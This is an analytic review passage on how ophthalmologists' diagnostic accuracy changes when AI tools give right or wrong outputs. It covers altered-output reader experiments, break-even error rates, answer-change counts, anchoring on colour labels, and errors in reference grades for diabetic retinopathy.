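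The specialists created errors by picking three photographs of each disease in which infectious and immunological keratitis were hard to tell apart, and changing CorneAI's output to the wrong one. Twenty-three other ophthalmologists then classified all 60 photographs as infectious or immunological, first alone and later with CorneAI's outputs, 18 of which were now wrong.

| CorneAI's output | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Change |
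|---|---|---|---|
| Right (42 photographs) | 83.3% | 92.1% | +8.8 points |
| Altered to be wrong (18 photographs) | 56.3% | 38.2% | −18.1 points |
| All 60 photographs | 75.2% | 75.9% | +0.7 points |

The AI had two substantial effects in opposite directions (both P < 0.001), but the overall change was not significant (P = 0.59). A study that reported only this average would have suggested that the AI hardly affected anyone.

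There were only two possible answers, so a reader who got an altered photograph wrong gave the same answer as the AI. By that measure, readers adopted 61.8% of the wrong outputs. But they had already got 43.7% of these answers wrong without the AI, so the loss was only the remaining 18 points. The 23 readers each judged 18 photographs, giving 414 answers per round. If these were independent, the margin of error would be about ±7 points, which leaves little doubt that the wrong outputs did harm. With the AI, readers also scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. As in the glaucoma study, the unassisted round came first, so practice could only have made the loss look smaller.

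The right-wrong gap was 92.1 − 38.2 = 53.9 points, more than three times the gap in the glaucoma study. The formula for the gap divides the two studies' gaps quite differently.

| Percentage points | Glaucoma photographs | Corneal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wrong gap | 16.0 | 53.9 |
| Difference in difficulty, U₁ − U₂ | 0 (assumed) | 27.0 |
| Gain on right outputs, G | 15.5 | 8.8 |
| Loss on wrong outputs, L | 0.5 | 18.1 |

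Half of the gap in the corneal study arose because the researchers altered the AI's outputs for the most difficult photographs. But the loss was also much larger than in the glaucoma study, perhaps partly because readers in the corneal study had only two answers to choose from. A reader who doubted their own answer could only switch to the AI's. The glaucoma study had four levels of severity, so a doubtful reader could choose a level other than the AI's.

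### Losses on infections and immunological disease

The results for each disease show whether readers made the more dangerous mistake. Each figure below comes from three altered photographs and 69 answers, so differences between diseases are unreliable.

| Altered photographs | Correct without AI | Correct with wrong output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial keratitis | 27.5% | 15.9% | 12 points |
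| Fungal keratitis | 81.2% | 59.4% | 22 points |
| *Acanthamoeba* keratitis | 78.3% | 66.7% | 12 points |
| Peripheral ulcerative keratitis | 73.9% | 47.8% | 26 points |
| Marginal keratitis | 44.9% | 18.8% | 26 points |
| Phlyctenular keratitis | 31.9% | 20.3% | 12 points |

(The 59.4% for fungal keratitis is a correction. Maehara and colleagues print 15.9%, the same number as for bacterial keratitis, but their results for the separate groups of readers and their overall average both require 59.4%.)

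Accuracy on the three infections together fell from 62% to 47%. Ophthalmologists mistook an infection for a disease that doctors treat with steroids in 31 more of the 207 answers. Accuracy fell more on the three immunological diseases, from 50% to 29%.

Maehara and colleagues highlight the very low accuracy on bacterial keratitis when the AI was wrong, because the disease can lead to blindness. But nearly three quarters of readers' answers on these photographs were wrong even without AI, so most of the low score is due to how misleading the photographs were. Wrong outputs caused a larger measured drop in accuracy on fungal keratitis, which readers usually recognised without AI.

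The pooled loss also conceals large differences between readers. Corneal specialists lost much less than other ophthalmologists and residents did.

### The break-even error rate

These results contain everything that the net-effect formula needs. With G = 8.8, L = 18.1 and an error rate of 30%, the predicted change is

0.70 × 8.8 − 0.30 × 18.1 = 6.2 − 5.4 = +0.7 points,

which matches the observed change from 75.2% to 75.9%. It has to match, since the formula only puts the two groups of photographs back together. Assistance would break even at an error rate of

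8.8 / (8.8 + 18.1) = 0.33,

or about 33%. The researchers happened to choose a rate just below this. Maehara and colleagues suggest that a system with an accuracy of around 70% does not significantly change how well ophthalmologists diagnose. That holds for the average in their experiment, but it depends on these values of G and L.

CorneAI is normally wrong less often. Maehara and colleagues give its accuracy in a clinical setting as 86%, an error rate of 14%. At that rate, the formula predicts

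0.86 × 8.8 − 0.14 × 18.1 = 7.6 − 2.5 = +5.0 points.

The 86% comes from a companion study, *Artificial intelligence support improves diagnosis accuracy in anterior segment eye diseases* (Maehara, Ueno and colleagues, 2025), which tested CorneAI on 100 photographs of 50 eyes, half taken with a smartphone and half through a slit lamp. The figure covers all nine conditions, including some that CorneAI identified every time. It did worse on keratitis, getting 10 of 12 infectious and 6 of 10 immunological photographs right. The combined error rate is 27%, at which the formula predicts an improvement of only 1.5 points. The sample is tiny, and in some of these errors CorneAI mistook keratitis for a different condition, such as a scar or a cataract. Even so, a clinic that wants help with the decision about steroids should not rely on the average for nine conditions.

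The projection is also rough for other reasons. If practice raised accuracy by just one point between the rounds, the true net effect at a 30% error rate would be slightly negative instead of slightly positive. G and L may also change with the error rate. Before the experiment, two of the researchers tried a version with half the outputs wrong. So many were obviously incorrect that they stopped trusting the system, which is why they settled on 30%. Readers might trust a system more if it erred 14% of the time, which could increase both the gain from right outputs and the loss from wrong ones.

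The break-even rate also compares a gain on easier photographs with a loss on harder ones. Without AI, readers got 16.7% of the correctly labelled photographs and 43.7% of the difficult ones wrong. CorneAI's outputs removed about half of the errors on the correctly labelled photographs. If correct outputs had removed the same share of errors on the difficult photographs, the gain would have been about 23 points, and the break-even rate for those photographs would have been 23/(23 + 18.1), or 56%. Nobody measured that gain, because every reader saw the difficult photographs with altered outputs. CorneAI had classified these photographs correctly, so its unaltered outputs might have raised overall accuracy by about 13 points.

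### How real errors differ from altered ones

The companion study offers a check on the projection, because its readers saw CorneAI's real errors. Forty ophthalmologists classified the 100 photographs into the nine conditions, first alone and then with CorneAI two to four weeks later. Their accuracy rose 9.6 points, from 79.2% to 88.8%, whereas the formula predicts a rise of 5.0 points. The task was different and practice may have contributed here too, so the comparison cannot show which part of the projection was wrong. One possibility is that the real errors did less harm than the altered ones.

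Maehara and colleagues published results for a few photographs in which CorneAI assigned a noticeable likelihood to more than one condition. In four of these photographs, the condition it ranked first was wrong.

| True condition | CorneAI's first choice | Likelihood it gave the true condition | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clouded lens | Swollen cornea (bullous keratopathy) | 0.11 | 14.3% | 29.3% |
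| Clouded lens | Deposit in the cornea | 0.18 | 83.3% | 90.2% |
| Immunological keratitis | Scar | 0.10 | 88.1% | 82% |
| Immunological keratitis | Clouded lens | Not listed | 21.4% | 9.8% |

Average accuracy on these four photographs was 52% without AI and 53% with it. Readers did worst where the true condition was missing from CorneAI's list. This pattern resembles the result for the photograph from Google's experiment on which a small score for moderate DR may have prompted doctors to look more carefully. But four photographs are too few to establish this pattern, and the researchers chose them because CorneAI was uncertain. Readers' accuracy might fall far more when a system makes real errors with confidence.

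Other tests of CorneAI suggest that its output is often uncertain when it confuses the two kinds of keratitis. In *Analysis of the performance of the CorneAI for iOS*, Taki, Ueno and colleagues (2024) pointed a smartphone running the system at 357 photographs printed in the journal *Cornea*. Its first choice was right for 111 of 122 infections but only 11 of 26 cases of non-infectious keratitis. In ten of the other 15, its second choice was right. If the altered displays in the experiment gave a high likelihood to the wrong disease and almost none to the right one, they left out a hint that the real system would often have given readers.

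When its outputs were not altered, CorneAI classified about a third of the non-infectious cases as infections but rarely missed an infection. A doctor who adopted these errors would more often withhold steroids from someone who needed them than give them to someone with an infection. The altered outputs contained equal numbers of both mistakes, so they included missed infections, the more dangerous mistake, more often than this test would suggest.

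Many of the real errors involved unusual eyes. The journal photographs included keratitis caused by rare diseases of the blood vessels, which CorneAI misclassified as scars. CorneAI was trained on photographs of brown-eyed Japanese patients, and it sometimes classified healthy eyes with blue irises as scarred or as having a tumour. An ophthalmologist would probably dismiss a tumour warning on a healthy blue eye at once, but might have seen no more cases of the rare diseases than CorneAI was trained on. Difficult cases are common in practice, as Maehara and colleagues say in defence of choosing them, but a case that is difficult for a person is not necessarily difficult for CorneAI, which had classified all 18 of these photographs correctly.

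### Fabricated errors in diabetic retinopathy

No one appears to have run a comparable experiment with clinicians who grade DR. The nearest equivalent is *Simulating Clinical AI Assistance using Multimodal LLMs*, which used language models in place of clinicians and set the AI's stated sensitivity and specificity at 70%, 80% or 90%. The same design with clinicians could measure how much a claim of high accuracy adds to the harm from a wrong label, which the glaucoma study could not do because all of its readers were given the same claim.

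*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a 2026 paper on finding DR lesions, describes a system in which an AI draws boxes around suspected lesions and clinicians correct them. The paper warns that clinicians may be more likely to accept a confident but wrong box than to make the same mistake on an unmarked photograph, and it proposes measuring how often this happens, particularly with microaneurysms. Confusing these with small haemorrhages can change an eye's grade between mild and moderate. Researchers could therefore label each photograph "mild" for some graders and "moderate" for others, and count how many more patients the second group referred.

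## Changed answers, average results and observation in the clinic

Changes in opposite directions can offset each other in an average, as they did in the corneal experiment. Researchers can count those changes separately in answer-first studies, where readers give an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. In one such study, 33 ophthalmologists corrected about eleven wrong answers for every right answer they changed to a wrong one. But when a wrong suggestion contradicted a right answer, they may have abandoned the right answer about a third of the time.

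### Possible outcomes of a suggestion

The reader's first answer, the AI's suggestion and the reader's final answer can each be right or wrong. Of the eight possible combinations, six matter most.

| First answer | AI's suggestion | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Corrected |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Misled |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rightly resisted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrongly resisted |
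| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both wrong |
| Right | Right | Right | Both right |

In the other two combinations, a reader abandons a right answer that the AI supported, or finds the right answer after the AI suggests a wrong one. The first should be rare. The second can happen when the AI lists several diseases and the right one is lower on the list.

The chance *p* that a wrong output turns a right answer into a wrong one is the number of misled answers divided by the number of misled plus rightly resisted answers. The loss on wrong outputs, L, is the number of misled answers minus the number of wrong answers that readers corrected after a wrong suggestion, all divided by the total number of answers given after wrong suggestions. Both calculations need a count of answers that followed wrong suggestions.

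### The ReVision reader study

Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice*, tested ReVision, a model that learned from 485,980 fundus photographs paired with specialists' written reports. Thirty-three ophthalmologists, ranging from trainees to chief physicians, each diagnosed the same 154 photographs from a list of 21 conditions and rated their confidence. They then saw the five diseases and five lesions the model ranked most likely, along with a set of heatmaps, and could revise their diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 73.2%.

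Guo and colleagues report what happened to changed and kept answers as two separate sets of percentages. They do not say in the text how many answers readers changed, but the rise in accuracy reveals it. If readers changed a share *m* of all answers, then

m × (0.704 − 0.063) = 0.148,

because 70.4% of the changes were from wrong to right and 6.3% were from right to wrong. This gives m = 0.231, or about 1,173 of the 5,082 answers. The resulting counts imply an initial accuracy of 58.4%, which matches the published figure.

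| What the reader did | Published share | Approximate number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from wrong to right | 70.4% of changed answers | 826 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 6.3% of changed answers | 74 |
| Changed from one wrong answer to another | 23.3% of changed answers | 273 |
| Kept a right answer, AI right | 70.5% of kept answers | 2,756 |
| Kept a wrong answer, AI right | 19.5% of kept answers | 762 |
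| Kept a right answer, AI wrong | 3.5% of kept answers | 137 |
| Kept a wrong answer, AI wrong | 6.5% of kept answers (the remainder) | 254 |

The 3.5% is a share of all kept answers, so it doesn't measure how often readers resisted wrong suggestions. In most of the kept answers, the AI had agreed with a correct diagnosis. A more accurate AI would make the 3.5% smaller even if readers resisted its errors just as often. The 6.3% has a similar problem, because its denominator consists mostly of corrections.

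The counts allow a better estimate of *p*. Suppose that a suggestion counts as wrong when the AI's first choice was wrong, and that all 74 spoiled answers followed a wrong suggestion. Wrong suggestions then contradicted 74 + 137 = 211 right answers, and readers changed 74 of them, or 35%. The true value of *p* would be lower if readers spoiled some of the 74 for other reasons.

The loss, L, is harder to estimate. At least 465 answers came after a wrong suggestion, made up of the 391 that readers kept and the 74 they changed from right to wrong. The loss is therefore at most 74/465, or 16 percentage points. If the 273 changes from one wrong answer to another also came after wrong suggestions, the loss falls to 10 points. It falls to zero if readers made just 74 of their 826 corrections by choosing a disease further down the AI's list. Since every reader saw every photograph, 465 answers correspond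 to only about 14 photographs, so a few unusual eyes could strongly affect any of these estimates.

Readers kept 762 wrong answers when the AI had suggested the right one, about ten times the number of right answers they changed to wrong ones after a wrong suggestion. In at least 48% of cases where the reader was wrong and the AI was right, the reader did not adopt the AI's answer. Readers also resisted correct suggestions in Google's experiment and the glaucoma referral study, but in this study, having them answer before seeing the AI's suggestion may have contributed. Trainees switched more readily than experts when the AI disagreed with them.

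Guo and colleagues suggest that even changes from one wrong diagnosis to another had practical value because they led readers to re-examine the photograph, but they give no evidence that patients would benefit. The 254 answers on which reader and AI were both wrong leave accuracy unchanged but may still matter. Readers' confidence tended to rise when the AI agreed with them, and a doctor who is more confident in a wrong diagnosis may be less likely to order another test.

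The study did not test how often readers changed their answers on a second look without the AI, so some of the changes may have happened for reasons other than its suggestions. Guo and colleagues also left out poor-quality photographs and eyes with more than one disease, both of which are common in clinics and likely to cause AI errors.

### An average from 24 ophthalmologists

Before-and-after answers are useful only if researchers publish the changes in both directions. Chen, Keenan and colleagues (2025) had an unusually good opportunity to do this in *AI Workflow, External Validation, and Development in Eye Disease Diagnosis*. They asked 24 ophthalmologists, 13 of them retina specialists, to grade age-related macular degeneration in 240 patients, 40 at each of six severity levels. Every ophthalmologist graded every patient both with and without the AI, with a month's break between the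 two readings. The researchers shuffled the patients and alternated the order of conditions.

The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 100. For a given level, F1 combines the share of patients at that level whom readers identified and the share of answers naming that level that were right. The mean score rose from 37.7 to 45.5 with the AI. Scores improved for 23 of the 24 ophthalmologists and fell by 0.26 points for the other.

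The article does not report how many answers changed from right to wrong, or how readers did when the AI was wrong. The AI's F1 score on these patients was about 48. Because there were equal numbers of patients at each severity level, this suggests the AI gave the wrong severity for roughly half of them. If so, 24 ophthalmologists gave about 3,000 answers while seeing wrong AI output. Each ophthalmologist also assessed the same photographs without the AI, so the researchers could calculate L directly.

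Without that calculation, the average is consistent with very different responses to the AI's errors. If F1 behaves roughly like accuracy and half the outputs were wrong, the rise of 7.8 points means that G was about 16 points larger than L. Right outputs might have added 16 points while wrong ones did no harm, or right outputs might have added 31 points while wrong ones took away 15. In the second case, about one in seven patients with a wrong output would have received a worse grade because of it.

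The results for late macular degeneration, the stage that threatens sight, are one reason the breakdown would be useful. The AI was comparatively weak at detecting it, and 18 of the 24 ophthalmologists did better with assistance than the AI did alone. Their scores rose by only about four points on average, which could have been chance (P = 0.18), and eight of them did not improve. Wrong outputs may have lowered some of these readers' scores. On overall severity, however, the AI alone outscored 19 of the 24 ophthalmologists who used it.

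### Worsened answers among four doctors

Researchers at two Korean hospitals published the number of answers that got worse. In *AI-Augmented Fundus Disease Screening by Non-Ophthalmologist Physicians*, Kim and Song (2025) asked two endocrinologists, a rheumatologist and a surgeon to read 500 fundus photographs, first alone and then, at least six weeks later, with an AI that showed a probability for each disease and coloured suspected lesions. Song is an inventor on the AI's patent.

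Kim and Song's preprint of the same title (2025) gives average accuracy as 82.8% without the AI and 91.1% with it. The abstract of the journal version repeats those figures, but its results section gives 43.9% and 64.7%. The two sets of percentages may come from different scoring rules, such as one that marks each disease separately and one that requires the whole diagnosis to be right. The preprint and the journal version give the same counts of improved and worsened answers, which fit neither set of percentages.

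| Reader | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net change, as a share of 500 photographs | Gain in preprint | Gain in journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 113 | 38 | +15.0 points | +5.5 | +20.9 |
| S | 198 | 83 | +23.0 points | +6.6 | +21.0 |
| C | 237 | 36 | +40.2 points | +11.1 | +20.9 |
| Y | 203 | 32 | +34.2 points | +9.8 | +20.6 |

Leaving out the 99 photographs that the researchers classed as unreadable does not make the figures match either, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Every version of the figures still shows an improvement for all four doctors.

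If the counts are right, 189 answers got worse and 751 got better, a ratio of about one to four. Not all of the 189 can be harm from wrong outputs. The AI was right on 84.5% of the photographs, so it was wrong on about 78. Reader S had 83 worsened answers, so at least five of them must have been on photographs that the AI got right.

The long gap between readings probably explains many of the changes. People who find a task difficult often answer differently the second time. If a doctor's answers drifted from right to wrong on 5% of photographs and from wrong to right on another 5%, a second reading without AI would produce 25 worsened answers and 25 improved ones. Three of the four doctors had 32 to 38 worsened answers, not far above the 25 in this hypothetical example. The ophthalmologists in the ReVision study revised their answers immediately, so this kind of drift should have affected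 them less.

Kim and Song describe the safety profile as favourable, but they do not say how often the doctors followed the AI when it was wrong. For DR, each doctor averaged 59.5 false alarms and 22.2 misses alone, compared with 21.8 false alarms and 14.8 misses with the AI. The AI by itself made six false alarms and six misses. Even if the doctors repeated all six of its misses, they each missed an average of about nine other cases that it had detected.

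### What happens to patients the AI clears

*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* covers routine screening in Navarre, Spain, where four general practitioners decided which patients an ophthalmologist should assess. From July 2020, they saw the AI's proposal before they looked at the photographs. Between then and the end of 2023, they accepted 94.6% to 99.9% of its proposals not to refer a patient, depending on the doctor, but only 23.4% to 86.6% of its proposals to refer.

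Most of the patients the AI cleared probably had no referable disease, so the doctors' high agreement on these patients doesn't prove that they deferred to the AI. They did not defer when it proposed a referral. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* also reports a check of 328 referral proposals that the doctors had overruled after grading the eyes as mild. An ophthalmologist who did not know the earlier decisions judged 93% of these patients referable.

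The developers looked for the AI's misses only among patients whom it had cleared and a doctor had referred anyway. They found no confirmed case of sight-threatening DR and concluded that the AI could safely do the first stage of screening alone. But if the AI and the doctor both missed the disease, no ophthalmologist saw the photographs, so the analysis would not include the miss. The doctors were also a weak check on the AI, because in a comparison from routine practice they had identified only 43% of 30 patients whom ophthalmologists considered referable. Finding the AI's misses therefore depends heavily on how carefully doctors examine the patients it clears, which referral records do not show.

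### Coloured labels in a Danish hospital

Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) watched doctors make this kind of decision at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark, which had used a commercial AI system in DR screening since 2018. For *If I Had All the Time in the World*, they interviewed seven ophthalmologists and observed three of them at work for about four hours each. The study shows how a wrong output could cause a doctor to miss disease, but it cannot show whether the system did so because the researchers did not measure accuracy.

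The system looked for two kinds of lesion, microaneurysms and haemorrhages, and drew a black outline around each one it found. It also coloured the edges of each photograph green if it found no lesions, yellow if it found one to three, and red if it found more. The colours did not represent a grade of DR. An eye with new vessels, macular oedema or cotton-wool spots could still be labelled green if the system found no microaneurysms or haemorrhages. Two of the ophthalmologists were unsure what some of the colours meant.

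Each patient had ten photographs, five of each eye. The ophthalmologists usually spent about 15 seconds on each photograph, but only about five when the system labelled all ten green. Several said that green labels made them go faster or feel more secure. One who had complained that the system was not good enough for him to ignore green images also said that he went through them quickly when every label was green.

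Some of this difference would exist without the AI, because a healthy retina gives a doctor less to examine. Bach and colleagues did not time the same doctors on similar patients without labels, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from the labels. The doctors' explanations suggest that the labels contributed.

They had also noticed that the system often marked harmless pigment as a lesion and sometimes missed microaneurysms and haemorrhages. One ophthalmologist recalled a photograph that the system had labelled green even though it showed a large tumour. The system was not designed to find tumours, so this was not a malfunction, but the label would have misled a doctor who took green to mean "healthy".

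### How a green label could lead to missed disease

A second reader protects patients best by looking carefully at the eyes that the first reader got wrong. Green labels can lead doctors to do the opposite and spend the least time on the eyes in which the system has missed something.

Suppose that 1,000 patients have DR and the system wrongly labels 100 of them green. A doctor who spends 15 seconds on each photograph misses the disease in 20% of patients, and one who spends five seconds misses it in 50%. Without labels, the doctor spends 15 seconds on every photograph and misses 200 patients, including 20 of the 100 that the system would have missed. With labels, the doctor spends five seconds on each green photograph and misses 50 of those 100 patients. If yellow and red labels help the doctor miss only 10% of the other 900, the total falls to 140. In this invented example, the system reduces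 missed disease overall but more than doubles it among the patients it wrongly clears.

The system cannot compensate in this way for diseases it does not detect, such as tumours and glaucoma. A quicker look can therefore harm patients with those diseases but cannot help them. A reader study that covers only DR would not record this harm.

Five seconds may be enough for an experienced ophthalmologist to find most serious disease. Nobody in the Aalborg study measured whether it was.

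### Ways to reduce anchoring, and the doctors' objections

Bach and colleagues attribute the doctors' behaviour to anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first information one receives. They built a prototype that used three established remedies for anchoring and showed it to six ophthalmologists, five of whom had taken part in the interviews.

| Remedy | How it worked in the prototype | Main objection |
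|---|---|---|
| Hear the story first | The doctor examined the plain photographs and entered a finding before seeing the AI's result | It removed the quick overview that the colours provided |
| Decision justification | A doctor who found an abnormality wrote down the reasons before seeing the AI's result | It took time and repeated what doctors already wrote in the patient's record |
| Consider the opposite | If the doctor found nothing but the AI did, the AI's finding appeared and prompted a second look | It could feel as if the AI was correcting the doctor |

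The remedies protect against different mistakes. Only the first makes the doctor search an eye without knowing that the AI has cleared it, so it is the most likely to catch the AI's misses. The third deals with disease that the AI has found and the doctor has overlooked, and four of the six ophthalmologists thought it would be the most helpful for avoiding missed details. When neither the doctor nor the AI found anything, the prototype only displayed a message that they agreed, which would not help uncover disease that both had missed.

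The most persistent objection was the extra time. Two ophthalmologists who relied on the colours said they would have to examine every photograph from scratch. At the speeds observed in the clinic, this would add about 100 seconds for each patient with ten green images, or an hour for every 36 such patients. Bach and colleagues cite an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which radiologists who recorded an answer first agreed with the AI less often but took no longer. That result may not apply in Aalborg, where much of the time saved seems to come from looking less closely at green images.

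Three of the ophthalmologists doubted that the remedies would make them more accurate, because they did not think their diagnoses could get much better. The other three expected to become more accurate but slower. Some liked having the AI check their work, while others did not think it was good enough. One compared it to a janitor lecturing an executive. All six thought the prototype could help train less experienced colleagues.

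Bach and colleagues did not test whether any of the remedies reduced errors. They recommend subtler designs, reminders about bias shown in the software, and using the remedies occasionally instead of for every patient. If a clinic hid the labels for one patient in ten, chosen at random, this would add an average of about ten seconds per patient with all-green images. The clinic could also compare its doctors' answers with and without the labels to estimate how the labels affect missed disease.

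## When the reference grade may be wrong instead of the AI

Every estimate of the loss on wrong outputs depends on the reference grades used to decide which outputs were wrong. If the AI is right and the reference grade is wrong, a study will count a reader who agreed with the AI as having been misled. Even very accurate grades can cause this problem, because graders' mistakes tend to be among the images where the AI disagrees with them. In a Chinese national screening programme, only about 1% of the grades were wrong, yet wrong grades explained nearly two thirds of the cases that the algorithm appeared to miss.

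### Four ways to choose the reference grade

| Reference | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single grade | One grader | Nobody catches the grader's mistakes |
| Majority vote | Several graders working separately | Those who overlook a faint lesion can outvote the one who saw it |
| Adjudication | Several graders, who discuss disagreements until they agree | It takes a lot of specialists' time, and a panel can develop its own conventions |
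| Diagnosis in person | A clinician who examines the patient | The diagnosis may rest on information that is not in the image |

The two main experiments on diabetic retinopathy (DR) used reference grades of very different quality. Taly and colleagues report that three retina specialists adjudicated the grades in Google's experiment. Djoumessi and colleagues took their photographs and grades from the public Kaggle collection. *An Interpretable Multiple-Instance Approach for the Detection of referable Diabetic Retinopathy* (2021) says that a single grader assessed each photograph in that collection. More than ten ophthalmologists later relabelled photographs from it for Ju, Wang and colleagues. In *Improving Medical Image Classification with Label Noise Using Dual-uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Ju, Wang and colleagues warn that even a majority vote can settle on the wrong diagnosis.

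References also differ in how well they predict what happens to patients. Domalpally, Chew and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Standard for Validation of Age-Related Macular Degeneration Screening Algorithms*, describe a four-level ranking whose top level requires an independent reading centre and a grading scale with a known link to visual outcomes. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* gives an example for DR, in which three reading-centre experts graded photographs and OCT scans separately and the majority grade became the reference. However, an expert using a scale linked to outcomes can still overlook a lesion.

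### What discussion finds that a vote misses

Krause and colleagues measured how much adjudication adds. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs separately, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Judged against that consensus, each specialist alone detected between 74% and 82% of eyes with moderate or worse DR. Their majority vote detected 88%, so the specialists graded about one in eight of these eyes as referable only after discussion. The vote was much worse on mild disease, grading 58 of 125 eyes as having no DR.

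Three other ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and their majority grade differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 of them. A retina specialist reviewed each of the 193 and assigned a likely reason for the disagreement.

| Reason for the disagreement | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 69 | 36% |
| Artefact or real lesion | 39 | 20% |
| Haemorrhage or microaneurysm | 30 | 16% |
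| Extent of the lesions | 26 | 13% |
| Haemorrhage or something else | 19 | 10% |
| Other | 10 | 5% |

Most of these disagreements were about tiny marks. If most graders overlook the same red dot, adding more votes does not help much, but in a discussion the one grader who noticed it can point it out.

Whether the AI or the reader is judged wrong can depend on whether the reference grade comes from a vote or a discussion. The ophthalmologists' majority vote missed 34 of the 210 eyes judged referable by discussion, and Google's model missed six, so the model must have flagged at least 28 of those 34. If the majority vote had been the reference, those flags would have counted as false alarms, and a reader who accepted them would have appeared to adopt the AI's errors.

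A weak reference can also hide improvements in the AI. Krause and colleagues gave their model sharper photographs, which should help it find microaneurysms, since these may fill only a pixel in a small image. They scored its detection of mild or worse DR by the area under the curve, which summarises performance at all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. This score rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades, but by less than 1% against the majority vote.

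Adjudication is fairly repeatable. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) compared five panels of three retina specialists that adjudicated the same 499 photographs. Weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.921 to 0.963 between the in-person panel and the four remote ones. But weighted kappa penalises small disagreements only lightly, so two panels with a kappa of 0.92 could still disagree about many eyes with mild disease. In Google's study, the specialists' majority vote scored 0.91 against their own consensus even though it cleared nearly half of the mild cases.

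High agreement may also reflect shared habits. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, two retina fellows reached a kappa of 0.91 on the international scale after eight consensus meetings. Google's specialists likewise settled on more precise definitions during their discussions, and later said they had graded more precisely than doctors do in everyday practice. A reader who follows everyday practice could be marked wrong against such a panel without having missed anything.

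### Label errors in a Chinese screening programme

*Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared an algorithm with human grades on 736,083 fundus photographs from 237,824 people. Graders with English screening qualifications had already sorted the photographs into referable and non-referable DR. A first grader assessed every photograph and a second checked all the positives but only a random 15% of the negatives, so most negative grades rested on one person's judgement.

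The researchers took random samples of the photographs where the algorithm and the human label disagreed. Two ophthalmologists graded them again without seeing either answer, and a senior colleague settled any differences.

| | Apparent misses (algorithm negative, label positive) | Apparent false alarms (algorithm positive, label negative) |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 9,339 | 57,886 |
| Photographs graded again | 880 | 2,710 |
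| Label wrong | 560 (63.6%) | 140 (5.2%) |
| Estimated wrong labels in the full set | 5,943 | 2,990 |

Together, the estimated errors affect 8,933 photographs, or 1.2% of the total. Correcting them raised the algorithm's sensitivity from 79.6% to 92.1% and its specificity from 91.6% to 92.1%. (The abstract gives 92.5% and 98.5%, but those figures come from an earlier laboratory test.)

The two kinds of disagreement differ so much because the algorithm tended to raise false alarms. It flagged about 55,000 photographs that were actually non-referable, far more than the roughly 3,000 referable ones that the graders had overlooked. It missed referable disease much less often, so when it cleared a photograph that a grader had called referable, the grader was usually wrong.

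When graders wrongly reported referable disease in an eye without DR, the eye was often very short-sighted (28.5% of these errors) or had macular degeneration, or the image contained an artefact. In 22% of these errors, the retina looked normal. When graders wrongly cleared an eye, the most common reason was overlooking scars from laser treatment (41.8%).

The correction depends on the photographs where the algorithm and the graders agreed, and Wang and colleagues checked few of these. Among 1,000 that both had called negative, one label (0.1%) was wrong. Wang and colleagues consider such errors too rare to change the results much. But with one error in 1,000, the true rate could statistically be as high as about 0.56%. At that rate, the 632,457 agreed negatives would include about 3,500 missed cases, and the algorithm's sensitivity would be about 85% instead of 92%.

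Some studies do not look for errors that the AI and the human grader share. In the Thai screening study, when the algorithm and the regional grader agreed on a photograph and no specialist had adjudicated it, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues used the agreed grade as the reference, so if both had missed the disease, the study counted both as right.

### How a wrong label can create harm or hide it

Suppose a study asks readers whether each eye has DR and classes the AI's output as wrong on 100 photographs. The AI really is wrong on 60 of them, but on the other 40 it is right and the reference label is wrong.

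| Invented figures | Really correct, alone | Really correct, with AI | Scored as correct, alone | Scored as correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (60 photographs) | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Label wrong (40 photographs) | 20 | 32 | 20 | 8 |
| All 100 | 62 | 74 | 62 | 50 |

The AI's real errors do no harm here, and its correct answers on the mislabelled photographs help readers grade 12 more of them correctly. Because those answers contradict the labels, the study scores all 12 as mistakes. It therefore reports that readers' accuracy fell by 12 percentage points when it rose by 12.

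When there are only two possible answers, the general formula is

measured loss = (1 − m)L + mG′,

where m is the share of supposed wrong outputs that are really right, L is the loss on the AI's real errors and G′ is the gain on the mislabelled photographs. In the example, L is zero, G′ is 30 points and m is 0.4, which gives 12.

At the rates found in the Chinese programme, wrong reference grades could distort the measured harm from misses much more than the harm from false alarms. Suppose that real AI errors lower readers' accuracy by 10 points, and that correct AI outputs on mislabelled photographs raise it by 20 but are scored as a loss because the label is wrong. If 5.2% of apparent false alarms were mislabelled, the measured loss would be 10.5 points, close to the true 10. If 63.6% of apparent misses were mislabelled, the measured loss would be 16.4 points, most of it from readers correctly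 following the AI.

Wrong labels can also make the loss look too small. If L is 30 points, G′ is 5 and m is 0.4, the formula gives 20, which understates the loss by a third.

Harm is even harder to detect when the AI and the label are wrong in the same way. For example, a grader and the AI might both call 20 diseased eyes healthy. If readers find the disease in 12 of those eyes alone but in only five with the AI, the wrong output has made them miss disease in seven more eyes. But because the study counts "healthy" as the correct answer, the readers' score appears to improve from eight correct to 15. A model trained on the same graders' labels may be especially likely to share their mistakes.

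### Re-examined false alarms in early diabetic retinopathy

Djoumessi and colleagues showed two clinicians 30 of their model's apparent false alarms, photographs it had classified as DR with more than 75% confidence. Boxes marked the suspicious regions. Some regions contained ambiguous marks unrelated to DR. More often, the clinicians found microaneurysms, exudates or other signs of the disease, but considered them too few or too mild for a diagnosis.

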